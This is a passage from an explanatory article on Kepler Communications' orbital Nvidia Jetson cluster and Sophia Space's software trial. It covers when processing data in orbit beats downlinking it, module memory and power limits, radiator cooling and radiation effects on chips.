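# Kepler's orbital GPU cluster and the Sophia Space software trial

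## What Kepler opened to customers in April 2026

Kepler Communications, a Toronto satellite company, runs ten satellites that pass data to one another by laser. In 2026 it began selling computing time on the 40 small Nvidia processors aboard them. Customers can send a program up to the satellites and process data there, instead of waiting for the raw data to come down. By April 2026 Kepler reportedly had 18 customers. On 13 April it gained a partner, Sophia Space, a startup that plans to build data centres in orbit and needed somewhere to test its software before launching its own hardware.

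The figure of 18 customers comes from the press. Other outlets credit it to the technology news site TechCrunch, and Kepler gave no count in its main announcements about the service. The August announcement, Kepler Communications' *Kepler Delivers Optical Infrastructure for Real-Time Space Operations* (2026), mentions only "a diverse customer set". Ladurantaye (2026), in *Kepler raises $615 million to build defence sensing network in orbit*, reported the company's claim at the end of November of tenfold customer growth in a year. The total can't be calculated from that without a starting number. Besides computing, Kepler sells data relay and room for other people's instruments, so the 18 could include firms that have never run a program on one of its processors.

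### Why satellites wait for the ground

Kepler's satellites fly in low Earth orbit, up to about 2,000 kilometres above the ground, where a satellite circles the planet in roughly 90 minutes to two hours. Many Earth-imaging satellites fly there too, because cameras capture more detail from close by. But a satellite in low orbit stays in view of a ground antenna for perhaps ten minutes at a time, and because the Earth turns beneath the orbit, on many circuits it doesn't come into that antenna's view at all.

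Sending data to the ground, which engineers call the downlink, is often the slowest part of a mission. A satellite may be within range of one of its operator's antennas for only a few minutes a day, according to *Satellite developer Kepler raises $430M in funding* (Deutscher, 2026), and a large file can take several days to come down. More antennas would help, but they would not relieve crowding in the radio bands that satellites use, which the trade outlet SatNews (2026) identifies as the other limit.

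Kepler sells two ways around this. The first is a relay network. A customer's satellite with no ground station in view sends its data to a nearby Kepler satellite, which relays it through others if necessary until it reaches one that has a ground station in view. This shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the amount of data. The second is to process the data in orbit and send down only the result. Deutscher gives the example of an investment firm that wants crop yields worked out from satellite images. The yields take up far less space than the images, so sending them uses less of the downlink.

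The ten satellites follow a dawn-dusk orbit, as the trade magazine Via Satellite reported before the launch. This near-polar orbit follows the line between day and night, where the Sun is rising or setting. The direction of the Sun shifts by about one degree a day as the Earth travels round it, so the plane of the orbit has to turn at the same rate. The extra mass at the Earth's equatorial bulge pulls the orbit slowly round, and the right combination of height and tilt makes it turn at the required rate. Any orbit that keeps pace with the Sun in this way is called sun-synchronous.

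Such an orbit gives the operator more solar power, because for most of the year the satellite never enters the Earth's shadow. In a profile of Starcloud, another firm that puts computers in orbit, the company research site Sacra estimates that solar panels there average over 95% of their full output, which reduces the need for large batteries. In most other low orbits, a satellite spends around a third of each circuit in the dark and has to store enough energy to keep running. This is a problem for any spacecraft, but a bigger one for a computer that customers expect to be available.

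### What each satellite carries

Each of the ten satellites has a mass of about 300 kilograms and carries several GPUs and terabytes of storage, according to Kepler Communications' *Kepler Successfully Launches First Tranche of Optical Relay Satellites* (2026). Via Satellite adds that each has at least four laser terminals, the swivelling units that aim a beam at another satellite, an aircraft or the ground. The 40 processors work out at four per satellite, a figure SatNews also gives. Deutscher says the satellites carry ordinary processors as well. Kepler's launch announcement didn't state a design life for the satellites, which makes it harder to plan a service around them.

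A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip that does many calculations in parallel. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images, which requires doing the same small calculation for millions of dots at once. GPUs also suit AI models, because running a model mostly involves multiplying large tables of numbers. The processors on Kepler's satellites belong to Nvidia's Jetson Orin family. A Jetson module is a complete small computer, with a GPU, a conventional processor and memory on a board that fits in one hand. Nvidia makes it for robots and other devices that have little power to spare, whereas a single GPU in a data centre on the ground can draw many times the power. Kepler named the family in its announcement but not the model, and the models differ several-fold in speed.

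These modules suit inference much better than training. To train a model, a computer runs it on a very large number of examples, measures how wrong each answer is, and repeatedly makes small adjustments to the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. It has to keep the model, the corrections, and many intermediate results in memory, and when many computers share the job, they must constantly exchange corrections. Inference means using the finished model. Its numbers stay fixed, and it processes a new image in one pass or, if it writes text, makes one pass for each piece of a word.

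A model for spotting ships in photographs might therefore need a large machine for days of training, but then fit on one small module and process new photographs as they arrive. NVIDIA's *Space Computing* describes AI in orbit in the same way, with the satellite running inference on board and sending down the processed result instead of the raw data. Training would normally take place on the ground, and the customer would upload the finished model.

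### Kepler before the laser network

A group of aerospace engineers from the University of Toronto started Kepler in 2015 (Boucher, 2026, *Kepler Series D raises $615 million, may be Canada's first space unicorn*). They named it after Johannes Kepler, the astronomer who worked out how bodies move in their orbits. Its first satellites were about the size of a shoebox, according to the blog New Space Economy, and had nothing to do with GPUs. Kulu's *Kepler Communications*, an entry in a database of very small satellites, lists their uses as store-and-forward and connecting devices. In store-and-forward, a satellite receives data by radio over one place, stores it, and sends it down when it passes over another. The data is therefore delayed, and Kepler now sells a way to avoid that delay.

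The company then moved to larger satellites and to lasers. When Kepler raised $92 million in 2023, the University of Toronto reported that the company planned to launch a laser relay network in 2024 alongside its existing radio network. The plan was for two rings of satellites in sun-synchronous orbits, nearly at right angles to each other. The launch slipped to the last quarter of 2025 and then to January 2026. Meanwhile, Kepler flew pathfinder satellites to test laser links to other satellites, to an aircraft and to the ground, and made all three kinds of link. According to the catalogue NewSpace Index, Kepler announced in May 2025 that it had successfully linked to a ground station by the French firm Cailabs.

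Sources disagree on the size of the network. Deutscher counts 12 relay satellites among the 33 that Kepler has launched, and says all 12 went up in 2026. Kepler gave the number as ten at the launch and again in March, when Kepler Communications' *Kepler Deploys First Space-Based, Scalable Cloud Infrastructure Powered by NVIDIA* (2026) put the 40 modules on "10 satellites". The module count also supports ten, since 12 satellites with four modules each would carry 48.

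The other two are probably prototypes. NewSpace Index lists two second-generation Kepler satellites, the first launched in 2023, which would account for the difference. Photo captions in Kepler Communications' *US Brochure* (2026) also distinguish a "Gen 2" satellite in orbit from the "Tranche 1" satellites. Deutscher's description of the remaining 21 as Earth observation craft is also hard to reconcile with Kulu's record, in which Kepler's small satellites carried data and did not take pictures. For customers running jobs, the cluster has ten nodes, each of which is one satellite's computer.

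### From the first offer to full service

Kepler first put computing on sale on 7 April 2025, nine months before the satellites flew. Customers could lease or buy a computer on board one of the relay satellites, then book laser links to move data to and from it (Kepler Communications, *Kepler Announces On-Orbit Compute Capacity on Optical Data Relay Network*, 2025). The first buyer, Axiom Space, an American company building a commercial space station, took two of the computers. At that point, Kepler described the coming tranche as nine satellites and a spare.

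All ten satellites launched on 11 January 2026 on a SpaceX Falcon 9 rocket from Vandenberg in California, alongside satellites from several other companies. Kepler then began commissioning, in which an operator switches on, checks and adjusts each system before relying on it. A laser network needs a lot of checking because every link depends on two moving satellites finding each other with a narrow beam.

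On 16 March Kepler announced that it had commissioned the computers. (SatNews mistakenly gives this as the constellation's launch date.) The 2025 announcement was about leasing or buying a particular machine, but Kepler now described a shared platform on which several customers could work at the same time, isolated from one another. A job could run on one satellite or across many, and if a satellite dropped out, its work could move to another. Kepler called this an "introductory" capability and said it would add more computing with each later tranche.

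The agreement with Sophia Space followed four weeks later. On 24 August, Kepler announced that the network was delivering commercial services to customers worldwide "as the first tranche completes commissioning". The trade press took this as the start of service. Via Satellite's *Kepler Launches Service on its New Optical Data Relay Constellation* (2026) described the service as "now active", and Riehl's *Kepler Communications' space-based data centres come online* (2026) reported that the company had just brought its relay service online.

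Kepler had already called the network "commercially operational" in March, before the April announcement that the press treated as the cluster's opening. The two statements can both be true if the service opened in stages, and there are signs that Kepler planned it that way. In a notice in Earth Imaging Journal, the company said the optical network was on course for "Initial Operating Capability" in early 2026. This military procurement term means that the first usable part of a system has gone into service while work on the rest continues. A sponsored article in Payload, a space industry newsletter, also put commissioning in early 2026, with operational service expected to follow.

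In April, a customer could probably sign a contract and perhaps run early jobs on satellites that had passed their checks, but could not yet rely on a finished network. Kepler has not said which parts were still unfinished between March and August. The laser links seem more likely than the processors, which the company had declared ready, but this is only a guess.

A company could also be a customer without using the computers. Axiom Space had bought its two machines before there was anything in orbit to put them on. Sophia Space signed in April for an upload that it hoped to make by the end of the year, according to Payload's *Sophia Space and Kepler Sign Agreement to Demo ODC Tech* (ODC stands for orbital data centre). EconoTimes' *Sophia Space Begins In-Orbit Trial of Software on Kepler Satellites* (2026) reported Sophia's announcement on 18 November that its software was installed on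 several of the satellites. The announcement came a little over seven months after the agreement and nearly three months after Kepler declared full service. Kepler's March announcement lists many possible uses for the computers, including analysing images and radio signals, but gives no example of a customer's job that had already run. The 18 customers are therefore better evidence that companies wanted access to the network in April than that they were computing on it.

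## Deciding whether a job belongs in orbit

A company with access to Kepler's computers has to decide which jobs to run on them. For most jobs, the choice depends on how soon the answer reaches the person who needs it. A computer on the satellite works more slowly than one on the ground, but it can start at once, while the one on the ground has to wait for the raw data to arrive.

### Comparing the two routes

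Start a clock when the satellite finishes collecting its data, and stop it when the customer has the answer. The two routes then take:

ground time = W + D/R + C

orbit time = c + w + d/R

Capital letters belong to the ground route and small letters to the orbital one. W is the total time the satellite spends waiting for a link, D is the volume of raw data in bits, and C is the time the ground computer needs. On the orbital route, c is the time the satellite's slower chip needs, w is the wait for a link once the work is done, and d is the size of the result. R is the speed of the link in bits per second, the same for both routes. The orbital route is quicker when

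c − C < (W − w) + (D − d)/R

A job finishes sooner in orbit only if the extra time on the slower chip is less than the time saved on waiting and sending. The wait can be much longer for a large file, which may need many passes over an antenna, than for a small result, which goes down on the next pass.

Suppose the link is always open, the result is tiny and the ground computer is very fast. Both waits disappear, and the condition becomes c < D/R. If the satellite's computer processes P bits of raw data per second, then c = D/P, and the condition simplifies to P > R. So a satellite with a permanent link saves time by computing on board only if its computer processes the data faster than the link can transmit it. A bigger file increases the time difference between the two routes but doesn't change which one is faster.

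The clock starts when collection ends, so work done earlier doesn't count. A computer that checks each image as the camera takes it may have little left to do when the clock starts.

In *StarMind*, Gong, Liu and colleagues (2026) also include in this sum the time a job queues for a processor and the time needed to check the result. *The Space above the Sky* (2025) adds another stage to the ground route, the transfer from the ground station to the data centre.

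Gong and colleagues applied their version to satellite radar, which can map small movements of the ground. They compared three ways of producing such a map:

- Sending the raw data to the ground took 146 minutes, including 70 minutes waiting for a pass and 40 minutes sending the data.
- Processing it on the satellite that collected it took 61 minutes.
- Passing it by laser to a better-equipped satellite took 41 minutes. The transfer used 8 of these, and the result came down through whichever satellite had an early view of a ground station.

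These times come from a model with assumed values, not from a flight. The transfer time and laser speed imply about 40 gigabytes of raw data and a ground link of about 133 megabits per second, a fifth of the laser link's speed. Much of the third route's advantage depends on that ratio. When Gong and colleagues varied the inputs, ground processing could be faster if the dataset was small and a pass was about to start. Moving the data to another satellite no longer saved time if the laser link was slow or the result was nearly as large as the raw data. They also expect little gain from jobs whose users eventually need all the raw data on the ground.

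### One terabyte by three routes

A satellite that can send data only to ground stations might pass over one six times a day, for ten minutes each time, and send 500 megabits per second. Each pass would bring down 37.5 gigabytes, so one terabyte of radar or camera data (8 trillion bits) would need 27 passes and take about four and a half days.

A larger network of stations shortens this considerably. According to *OrbitChain* (2025), five stations can bring down one terabyte a day from a Sentinel-2 satellite, one of a European series that photographs land. But the satellite generates about 2.7 terabytes a day, and some of the data waits up to 30 days. *Revisiting-Aware In-Orbit Edge Computing for Earth Observation* (2026) reports that only 2% of captured data reaches the ground. That can't be true of every satellite, since the Sentinel-2 figures work out to 37%. The 2% probably describes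 operators with far fewer stations.

The second route is to relay everything through Kepler. A customer can send up to 2.2 gigabits per second into the network, with a delay of less than 750 milliseconds to the ground, according to *Kepler Hosted*, Kepler Communications' data sheet for customers who want to fly their own equipment on its satellites. At full speed, the terabyte takes about 61 minutes. Kepler also advertises more than 20 terabytes of downlink a day, which is what a 2.2-gigabit link carries in about 20 hours. The downlink should therefore keep up with one busy customer, but it might not keep up with several if they share that allowance.

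The third route is to process the data on board and send only the detections, for example a 10-megabyte list of ships with a small picture of each. Sending this takes a fraction of a second, so nearly all the time is spent computing. Kepler's announcements don't give a processing speed, which depends on the model as well as the chip. *Onboard Marine Anomaly Detection on Φsat-2* (Szywala, Goudemant and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a program that looks for algae and other unusual patches in the sea takes five minutes per image on an older chip, the Intel Myriad 2. The estimate is based on ground tests with the same type of processor that Φsat-2, a small European Space Agency satellite, carries. Each image has eight colour bands and takes up roughly 200 megabytes, so the program processes about 0.7 megabytes per second.

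The table shows how long the same terabyte would take at that speed and at two assumed speeds for a faster computer. It leaves out computing time on the ground.

| Route for one terabyte | Time |
|---|---|
| Raw data through ground stations, 27 passes | about 4.5 days |
| Raw data through the relay at 2.2 gigabits per second | 61 minutes |
| Process at 0.7 megabytes per second | about 17 days |
| Process at 100 megabytes per second, then relay the detections | 2 hours 47 minutes |
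| Process at 100 megabytes per second, then wait for a ground station | up to about 7 hours |
| Process at 500 megabytes per second, then relay the detections | 33 minutes |

An onboard computer that processes 100 megabytes per second cuts the wait for an answer from days to hours if the satellite has only ground stations, but adds more than an hour and a half if it has an open relay link. To match the relay's 2.2 gigabits per second, the computer would have to process 275 megabytes per second, or about 69 for each of the four modules on a Kepler satellite. That threshold will rise if Kepler's next satellites, due in 2028, reach the 100 gigabits per second that Deutscher reports, which would transfer the terabyte in 80 seconds.

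Kepler therefore sells two services that partly compete with each other, since a better relay leaves less for the computers to save.

Where the data starts also matters. The third route assumes that the camera and the computer are on the same satellite. If a customer's own satellite takes the pictures, it has to send the raw data to Kepler by laser before a Kepler computer can start work. At 2.2 gigabits per second, that takes the same 61 minutes. Relaying the data to the ground then adds less than a second if the ground link is at least as fast as the laser link, so processing it on the way saves almost no time. In the radar example, the transfer was worthwhile because the laser link was five times faster than the link to the ground. Kepler's figures suggest no such gap for a single customer. The computers look more useful for instruments mounted on Kepler's own satellites, or for combining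 data from several spacecraft when the result is needed in orbit.

### When the relay isn't enough

A 2.2-gigabit-per-second link running all day moves just under 24 terabytes. Some instruments produce more than that and have to discard, compress or process some of their data on board, but most satellites produce far less. One Sentinel-2 satellite's daily output would cross the link in less than three hours, and seven or eight of these satellites would use up the 20 terabytes a day that Kepler advertises.

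The link may also be unavailable when it is needed, because Kepler Communications' customers may have to book their laser links. Deutscher reports that the 2028 satellites will extend the relay's coverage to 95% of low Earth orbit, so the present ten must cover less. A satellite in a coverage gap has to wait for a link, so W must be added back to the sum.

Speed can also matter when the satellite itself has to act on what it sees. *Flight of Dynamic Targeting on the CogniSAT-6 Spacecraft* (Chien, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2025) describes a satellite that looks ahead along its path, checks the view for clouds or hot spots, and uses the result to decide where to point its camera when it arrives. A satellite moving at about 7.5 kilometres per second covers 500 kilometres in a little over a minute. A relay could carry the picture down and an instruction back within that time, but any break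 in the link would make the satellite miss the shot.

In *Learning in Orbit* (2026), a model trained on board a spacecraft found the Moon in a stream of camera images, and the spacecraft turned to follow it. In early trials the spacecraft swung back and forth past the Moon, but it swung much less in two runs in late January 2026. It had to keep correcting its aim, so a dropped link would have been a bigger problem than a slow processor.

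Urgency alone is a weaker reason to run a job in orbit than it seems. A single 200-megabyte image crosses the relay in about 0.7 seconds, so an image of a fire can reach the ground almost as quickly as a fire alert. But the operator has to know which image to send first, because a terabyte holds 5,000 of them and the important one could be last in the queue. A small model that checks images as the camera takes them can move the important one to the front, and the rest can follow without any loss of data.

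Compression is another compromise. The University of Edinburgh says that its DeepSpace system can shrink images more than a hundredfold on board without losing accuracy. A hundredfold reduction would turn the terabyte into 10 gigabytes, which would take 36 seconds to send through the relay, or less than three minutes of a ground-station pass at the speed assumed above. But DeepSpace relies on super-resolution, in which a trained model estimates the fine detail missing from the smaller file. A customer looking for very small objects should therefore test DeepSpace on those objects first.

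The comparison also leaves out price. A customer who pays for each gigabyte relayed might prefer to process in orbit even if the answer comes an hour later.

### Checking whether the job fits

A job that would save time by running in orbit still has to fit the hardware. NVIDIA lists seven modules in the Jetson Orin family and rates their speed in TOPS, or trillions of operations per second, counting the low-precision arithmetic that AI models mostly use. These are peak speeds, and real jobs run slower.

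| Module | Speed (TOPS) | Memory (GB) | Power (watts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGX Orin 64GB | 275 | 64 | 15–60 |
| AGX Orin Industrial | 248 | 64 | 15–75 |
| AGX Orin 32GB | 241 | 32 | 15–60 |
| Orin NX 16GB | 157 | 16 | 10–40 |
| Orin NX 8GB | 117 | 8 | 10–40 |
| Orin Nano 8GB | 67 | 8 | 7–25 |
| Orin Nano 4GB | 34 | 4 | 7–25 |

Kepler Communications hasn't named its model, so it could be any of these. Other companies' choices don't show which one, because they vary. Planet, an American company that photographs the Earth, uses the AGX Orin on its Pelican satellites, according to NVIDIA (2026). NVIDIA's page about space computing also lists a satellite computer by EDGX that uses the smaller Orin NX.

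Kepler's 40 modules therefore have a combined peak of between 1,360 TOPS, if all are the slowest model, and 11,000 TOPS, if all are the fastest. Their combined memory is between 160 and 2,560 gigabytes.

Kepler's cluster can be compared with the H100, a data-centre GPU that Nvidia introduced in 2022. Nvidia rates a planned satellite computer with 72 of its newer Rubin GPUs at 3.6 exaflops, or about 50,000 trillion operations per second for each Rubin. It also says that a Rubin delivers up to 25 times the computing of an H100 for AI in space, though it made that comparison for a different Rubin module. Dividing 50,000 trillion by 25 gives about 2,000 trillion operations per second for an H100, which would make Kepler's whole cluster equal to between 0.7 and 5.5 H100s.

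That range overstates Kepler's computing power. Nvidia's figures for the Orin family assume the chip can skip half of a model's numbers because they are zero, which doubles the advertised speed. On the same basis, an H100 is rated at nearly 4,000 TOPS, so the cluster is equivalent to between a third of an H100 and nearly three H100s. Even this range combines all 40 modules, which are spread over ten satellites. The four modules on one satellite reach 1,100 TOPS at best, a little over a quarter of an H100.

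A model can run only if it fits in the module's memory. Its size is roughly the number of parameters, the model's internal numbers, multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. The module also needs room for its operating system, the image and the intermediate results. The main image-processing model in the Φsat-2 program has about a million parameters, which take up 4 megabytes at four bytes each. An object detector with 100 million parameters needs 200 megabytes at two bytes each. Both would fit in the memory of even the smallest Orin.

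Language models are much larger. One with 8 billion parameters needs 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which in practice means a 32-gigabyte module. If engineers store the parameters less precisely, at half a byte each, the model needs 4 gigabytes and barely fits on an 8-gigabyte module. A model with 70 billion parameters needs 35 gigabytes even at half a byte each, so only the two 64-gigabyte modules could hold it. It would also be slow, because the chip has to read all 35 gigabytes from memory to produce each token (a word or part of a word). The fastest Orin reads about 205 gigabytes per second, which limits it to about six tokens per second.

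If a model is too big for the satellite, the customer can run the first part on board and the rest on the ground, as *In-Orbit Computing for Remote Sensing* (2026) describes. The satellite then sends the intermediate results instead of the image, which saves time only if the results are smaller than the image.

Power sets another limit. At full load, four of the smallest Orin modules use up to 100 watts, four of the fastest up to 240, and four of the Industrial version up to 300. In *Kepler Hosted*, Kepler Communications offers a customer's equipment at least 400 watts, averaged over an orbit, at the end of the satellite's five-year design life. Any four Orin modules would fit within that.

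But the 400 watts may not apply to Kepler's own modules. The offer is for customer-supplied equipment, and Deutscher lists room for such equipment among the upgrades planned for 2028. The present satellites may have a different power supply, and their built-in computers may have a separate share of it. The modules also don't need full power all the time. In the Moon-tracking trials described in *Learning in Orbit*, the GPU worked in bursts of three or four seconds, so its average draw would have been well below its peak. A steady stream of images would keep a GPU much busier, and all the power it uses turns into heat that the satellite has to get rid of.

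### What AI on satellites has achieved

In the test closest to Kepler's hardware, Planet (2026) ran an aircraft detector on a Jetson Orin aboard its Pelican-4 satellite on 25 March 2026. The satellite photographed an airport at Alice Springs, Australia, from 500 kilometres up, and Planet said the model looked for aircraft "in moments". Planet reported 80% detection accuracy on raw imagery, before the usual corrections on the ground, but didn't say how many aircraft there were or whether the errors were missed planes or false alarms. It described the model as an early version that it was still improving. Planet hopes to cut the time to an answer from hours to minutes but hasn't reported a measured saving.

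Cloud detection has a longer record. Clouds spoil many images, and a satellite that detects them can avoid sending useless data. CloudScout, which flew on Φsat-1, the predecessor of Φsat-2, discards cloudy pixels with 92% accuracy, according to *Lightweight Cloud Masking Models for On-Board Inference in Hyperspectral Imaging* (2025). A customer would also want to know which kinds of error make up the other 8%. Sending cloud mislabelled as clear ground only wastes some downlink capacity, but if the satellite deletes clear ground mislabelled as cloud, that data is lost.

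There is more evidence that satellites detect ships and fires in orbit than that they do so accurately. UN-SPIDER's *AI-Enabled Onboard Edge Computing for Satellite Intelligence in Disaster Management*, an overview from a United Nations programme, lists ship detection and flood mapping among the jobs that Φsat-2 can run on its Myriad 2. *Assessing the Added Value of Onboard Earth Observation Processing* (Thind, Mwangi and colleagues, 2026) mentions real-time fire detection on the FOREST-2 satellite as a sign that the technology is maturing.

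The paper itself is about an Italian service for mapping burnt land, which will use the newer Myriad X chip. The targets are to deliver first information within minutes or hours, where the regular European service takes days, and to map burnt patches as small as three hectares with more than 95% accuracy. The team was still working on getting a burnt-area model into the service. Some of the improvement would come from a sharper camera, which would help just as much if the images were processed on the ground.

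#### A model trained on the wrong pictures

Szywala and colleagues give the fullest account of an on-board model, including what went wrong. They had to train their sea-monitoring program before Φsat-2 launched, so they had no pictures from its camera. Instead, they used Sentinel-2 images, which a simulator altered to resemble what the new camera would see. The program learned what normal sea looks like and flagged anything that differed. A further step sorted the flagged areas into algae, sediment or oil.

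On the simulated images, the program found 64% of the small image squares that contained algae and 55% of those with sediment. It found fewer than 3% of those with oil, and only 4% of its oil alarms were correct. Oil shows up better in infrared wavelengths that the Φsat-2 camera can't record, so the team had expected trouble with it, and more computing power would not have helped.

The program then ran correctly on the satellite but gave poor results. In a ground test using a real image and a copy of the satellite's system, its outputs almost exactly matched the reference outputs, differing in only 0.04% of pixels in the sorting step. Yet on real images it marked large areas of ordinary sea as unusual, mostly as sediment. The simulated images used a different brightness scale, and Sentinel-2 images show far less detail than those from the Φsat-2 camera. Szywala and colleagues conclude that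 engineers should test separately whether a program runs as intended and whether its detections are right. The same applies to Kepler's customers, who can't take a program's running correctly in orbit as evidence that its results are accurate.

The team retrained the program on real Φsat-2 images and left oil out. On eight test images, every alarm was correct and the program found 89% of the unusual squares. All three steps scored above 94% on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. But only two of the eight images contained algae or sediment, and the scoring had become more lenient where experts couldn't tell the two apart. The team also scored each step as though the previous one had made no mistakes. They did all this work on the ground and had not yet sent the retrained program to the satellite.

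#### Keeping the raw data

The team could make the repair only because Φsat-2 had sent full images to the ground. If the satellite had sent only a list of detections, the team would have seen many reports of sediment with no easy way to tell that most were false, and would have had no real images for retraining. Missed detections are even harder to notice than false ones when a satellite sends down only what it finds. Even with the full images, Szywala and colleagues couldn't tell whether some patches marked as algae were mistakes or real algae that the experts had overlooked.

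The Italian service allows for this because its satellites can send down either a finished map or the raw data, depending on cloud, image quality and how urgent the request is. A customer on Kepler's network could similarly send the detections first and keep the raw images on board until someone has checked the results. Sending down a random sample of the images in which the model found nothing would also help, since only these would show what it misses.

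Storage limits how long this can go on. Kepler advertises 8 terabytes for a customer's equipment, enough for eight jobs like the one in the example. Sending all 8 terabytes to the ground at 2.2 gigabits per second would take about eight hours. A customer who expects to need most of the raw data could book only the relay and save the cost of the computing.

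## Keeping commercial chips cool and free of errors

Nvidia designed the Orin modules for machines on the ground, where air carries away their heat and the atmosphere blocks most radiation from space, but a module in orbit has neither advantage.

### Getting rid of heat in a vacuum

On the ground, a fan blows air across a processor and the warm air carries the heat away. There is no air in a vacuum, so a satellite can lose heat only by radiating it, mostly as infrared light. A surface radiates

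P = ε σ A T⁴

P is the power in watts, A is the area in square metres and T is the temperature in kelvins. The Stefan–Boltzmann constant, σ, is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. The emissivity, ε, is the power the surface radiates as a fraction of what a perfect radiator would emit at the same temperature. It is about 0.9 for a good radiator coating.

At 300 kelvins (27 °C) and an emissivity of 0.9, each square metre of surface radiates 413 watts. Kepler offers 400 watts for a customer's equipment, more than any four Orin modules draw. Radiating 400 watts takes 0.97 square metres, or one side of a panel about a metre across.

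This leaves out the heat the panel absorbs. Sunlight delivers about 1,360 watts to each square metre facing it, so engineers point radiators away from the Sun. The Earth also gives off infrared, and a panel facing the ground from 600 kilometres up would absorb roughly 180 watts per square metre. Radiating the 400 watts would then take 1.7 square metres of panel. A dawn-dusk orbit helps because the Sun stays on one side of the satellite, so the opposite side can face dark sky for most of the year.

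The heat a radiator gives off rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so it can shed much more heat by running somewhat hotter. Doubling the heat a panel must shed raises its temperature from 27 °C to about 84 °C. The chip has to be hotter than the panel, since heat flows only from a warmer place to a cooler one.

A full data-centre rack is much harder to cool. A rack of 72 large GPUs draws roughly 120 kilowatts, which would require 290 square metres of radiator at 27 °C, more than the area of a tennis court, or 157 square metres at 77 °C. A panel that radiates from both sides needs half the area if neither side faces the Sun or the Earth.

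The heat also has to reach the radiator. On a small satellite, a metal plate can conduct it from the modules to an outer wall. Conduction is too slow over many metres, so large designs pump liquid instead. Nvidia's planned rack for space uses such a loop, with radiators that unfold in orbit, according to GeekRadar's *NVIDIA's Kyber Galaxy fits 72 GPUs into a smaller box* (2026). Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* says that nobody has yet deployed a radiator that performs well enough at data-centre scale, though prototype carbon panels have the right material properties. It estimates that thermal hardware makes up only 2–5% of an orbital data centre's total cost.

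Each Kepler satellite must cool only a few hundred watts of computing hardware. The company hasn't published the modules' operating temperature or said whether all four can run at full power indefinitely. A processor that gets too hot slows itself down, so a long job could take longer in orbit than in a ground test. Short bursts are easier to handle because the metal around the chip can absorb the heat and release it between runs. Some designs add a material that absorbs extra heat as it melts.

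### Sophia's plan for cooling without pumps

Sophia Space wants to avoid pumps even in large systems. Its planned computing module, TILE (Thermal Integrated LEO Edge, where LEO is low Earth orbit), is a slab with solar cells on one face, a radiator on the other and processors in between. Payload reports that the module measures one square metre, is one centimetre thick and has enough power for four Jetson Orins.

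GeekWire describes the tiles as four inches square, also with four processors. That size is hard to believe, because solar cells covering that area would produce about three watts, and even the smallest Orin needs seven.

The published patent application, *Space-Based Data Centers* (2025), describes the layers in order from the sunny side:

- Solar cells cover the front. Their surface can reach about 100 °C or more.
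- A gap, either empty or filled with insulation, slows the flow of heat from the cells to the electronics. Two plastic films, each 7 thousandths of a millimetre thick, can form its walls.
- The processors sit on a thin circuit board, spread out sideways instead of stacked.
- A sheet that conducts heat well, for example one of graphite, touches the processors and carries their heat outwards.
- The back surface, which may be aluminium, radiates the heat into space.

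In the application's worked example, 817 square centimetres of solar cells supply a 25-watt processor, or 306 watts per square metre. All of that power ends up as heat behind the gap. If the back has an emissivity of 0.9 and faces empty sky, it can radiate that much at only 5 °C. Adding tiles increases radiator area and power at the same rate, so in principle a large array runs no hotter than a small one. Leon Alkalai, Sophia's founder and chief technology officer, told GeekWire that the "eureka moment" came when the team balanced the absorbed sunlight, the chips' power needs and the heat leaving the back.

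The gap keeps the back of the tile much cooler. Suppose the cells absorb 90% of the sunlight and both faces have an emissivity of 0.9. If the gap insulated perfectly, the front would settle at about 93 °C, close to the application's figure, and the back at 5 °C. Without the gap, the whole slab would settle at about 58 °C, with the chips hotter still. A real tile would fall between the two, since some heat leaks through the supports and the Earth warms the back.

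The 25-watt processor covers 51 square centimetres, so it gives off about 4,900 watts per square metre, 12 times what a surface at 27 °C can radiate. The graphite sheet has to spread this heat over an area about 16 times the processor's before the radiator can shed it.

This design limits how densely Sophia can pack its processors. Of the 306 watts per square metre, the application allows 20% for power conversion, which leaves 245 watts. Four of the fastest Orins would use 240 watts, with almost nothing left for storage or networking. The application's one-megawatt module measures 60 metres by 60 metres.

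Tiles also exchange data by optical fibre but share no heat or electricity, so an overheating tile can't pass its heat to an idle neighbour. Instead, Sophia's software would move the work, as chief executive Rob DeMillo explained at a conference that Aerospace America covered in January 2026. The magazine also reports that only 8% of the power would go to anything besides computing. It compares this with 92% on Earth, but that figure includes the computing itself, so the comparison doesn't show the saving.

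The United States granted the patent jointly to Sophia and the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) on 14 July 2026, according to Sophia's announcement, reproduced in Pipeline's *New Patent for Space-Based Data Centers*. The broadest claim in the 2025 application covers the arrangement of solar cells, electronics and radiators, with some tiles for computing and others for networking and batteries. The gap and the graphite appear only in narrower claims. The wording may have changed before the grant. A patent also doesn't show that a device works, because examiners judge whether an invention is new without testing its cooling.

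Sophia hasn't flown a tile yet. In early 2026 it still had to test the cooling on the ground, according to AIChief, and its patent announcement gave no measured temperatures. Reim reports in *Sophia Space To Test Orbital Data Center Tech On Apex Sat* that Sophia plans to test TILE on another company's satellite in 2027. The earlier trial with Kepler can't show whether the tile's cooling works in orbit, because Sophia's software will run on Kepler's modules, which use Kepler's cooling.

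### What radiation does to a chip

Satellites in low Earth orbit fly through protons and electrons trapped by Earth's magnetic field. They also encounter bursts of particles from the Sun and cosmic rays from beyond the Solar System. These particles harm electronics in two ways.

One kind of radiation damage builds up gradually. Particles passing through a chip leave electric charge in its insulating layers, which slowly changes the voltage at which the transistors switch. Engineers measure the accumulated radiation dose in rads. One rad is a hundredth of a joule of energy absorbed per kilogram of material, and a krad is a thousand rads.

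A single particle can also disrupt or damage a chip. A heavy ion leaves a dense trail of charge as it crosses the chip, while a proton usually causes damage by hitting an atomic nucleus and scattering the fragments. The charge can flip a stored bit. A flipped bit in an image changes one pixel, but a flipped bit in the model's parameters makes the computer process every later image with a wrong number until someone reloads the model. A flip in the operating system or a control circuit can crash the computer. The particle can also cause a latch-up, in which supply current flows through an unintended path in the chip and can burn it out.

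| Effect | What the operator sees | What clears it |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulated dose | Idle current rises over months, then parts fail | Very little, as most of the damage is permanent |
| Flipped bit that the chip corrects | An entry in the error log | The chip's own correction |
| Flipped bit that the chip misses | A wrong answer, or no sign at all | Reloading the data, model or program |
| Crash | The computer stops replying | A reboot, or switching the power off and on |
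| Latch-up | A sudden rise in current, then heat | Cutting the power quickly |

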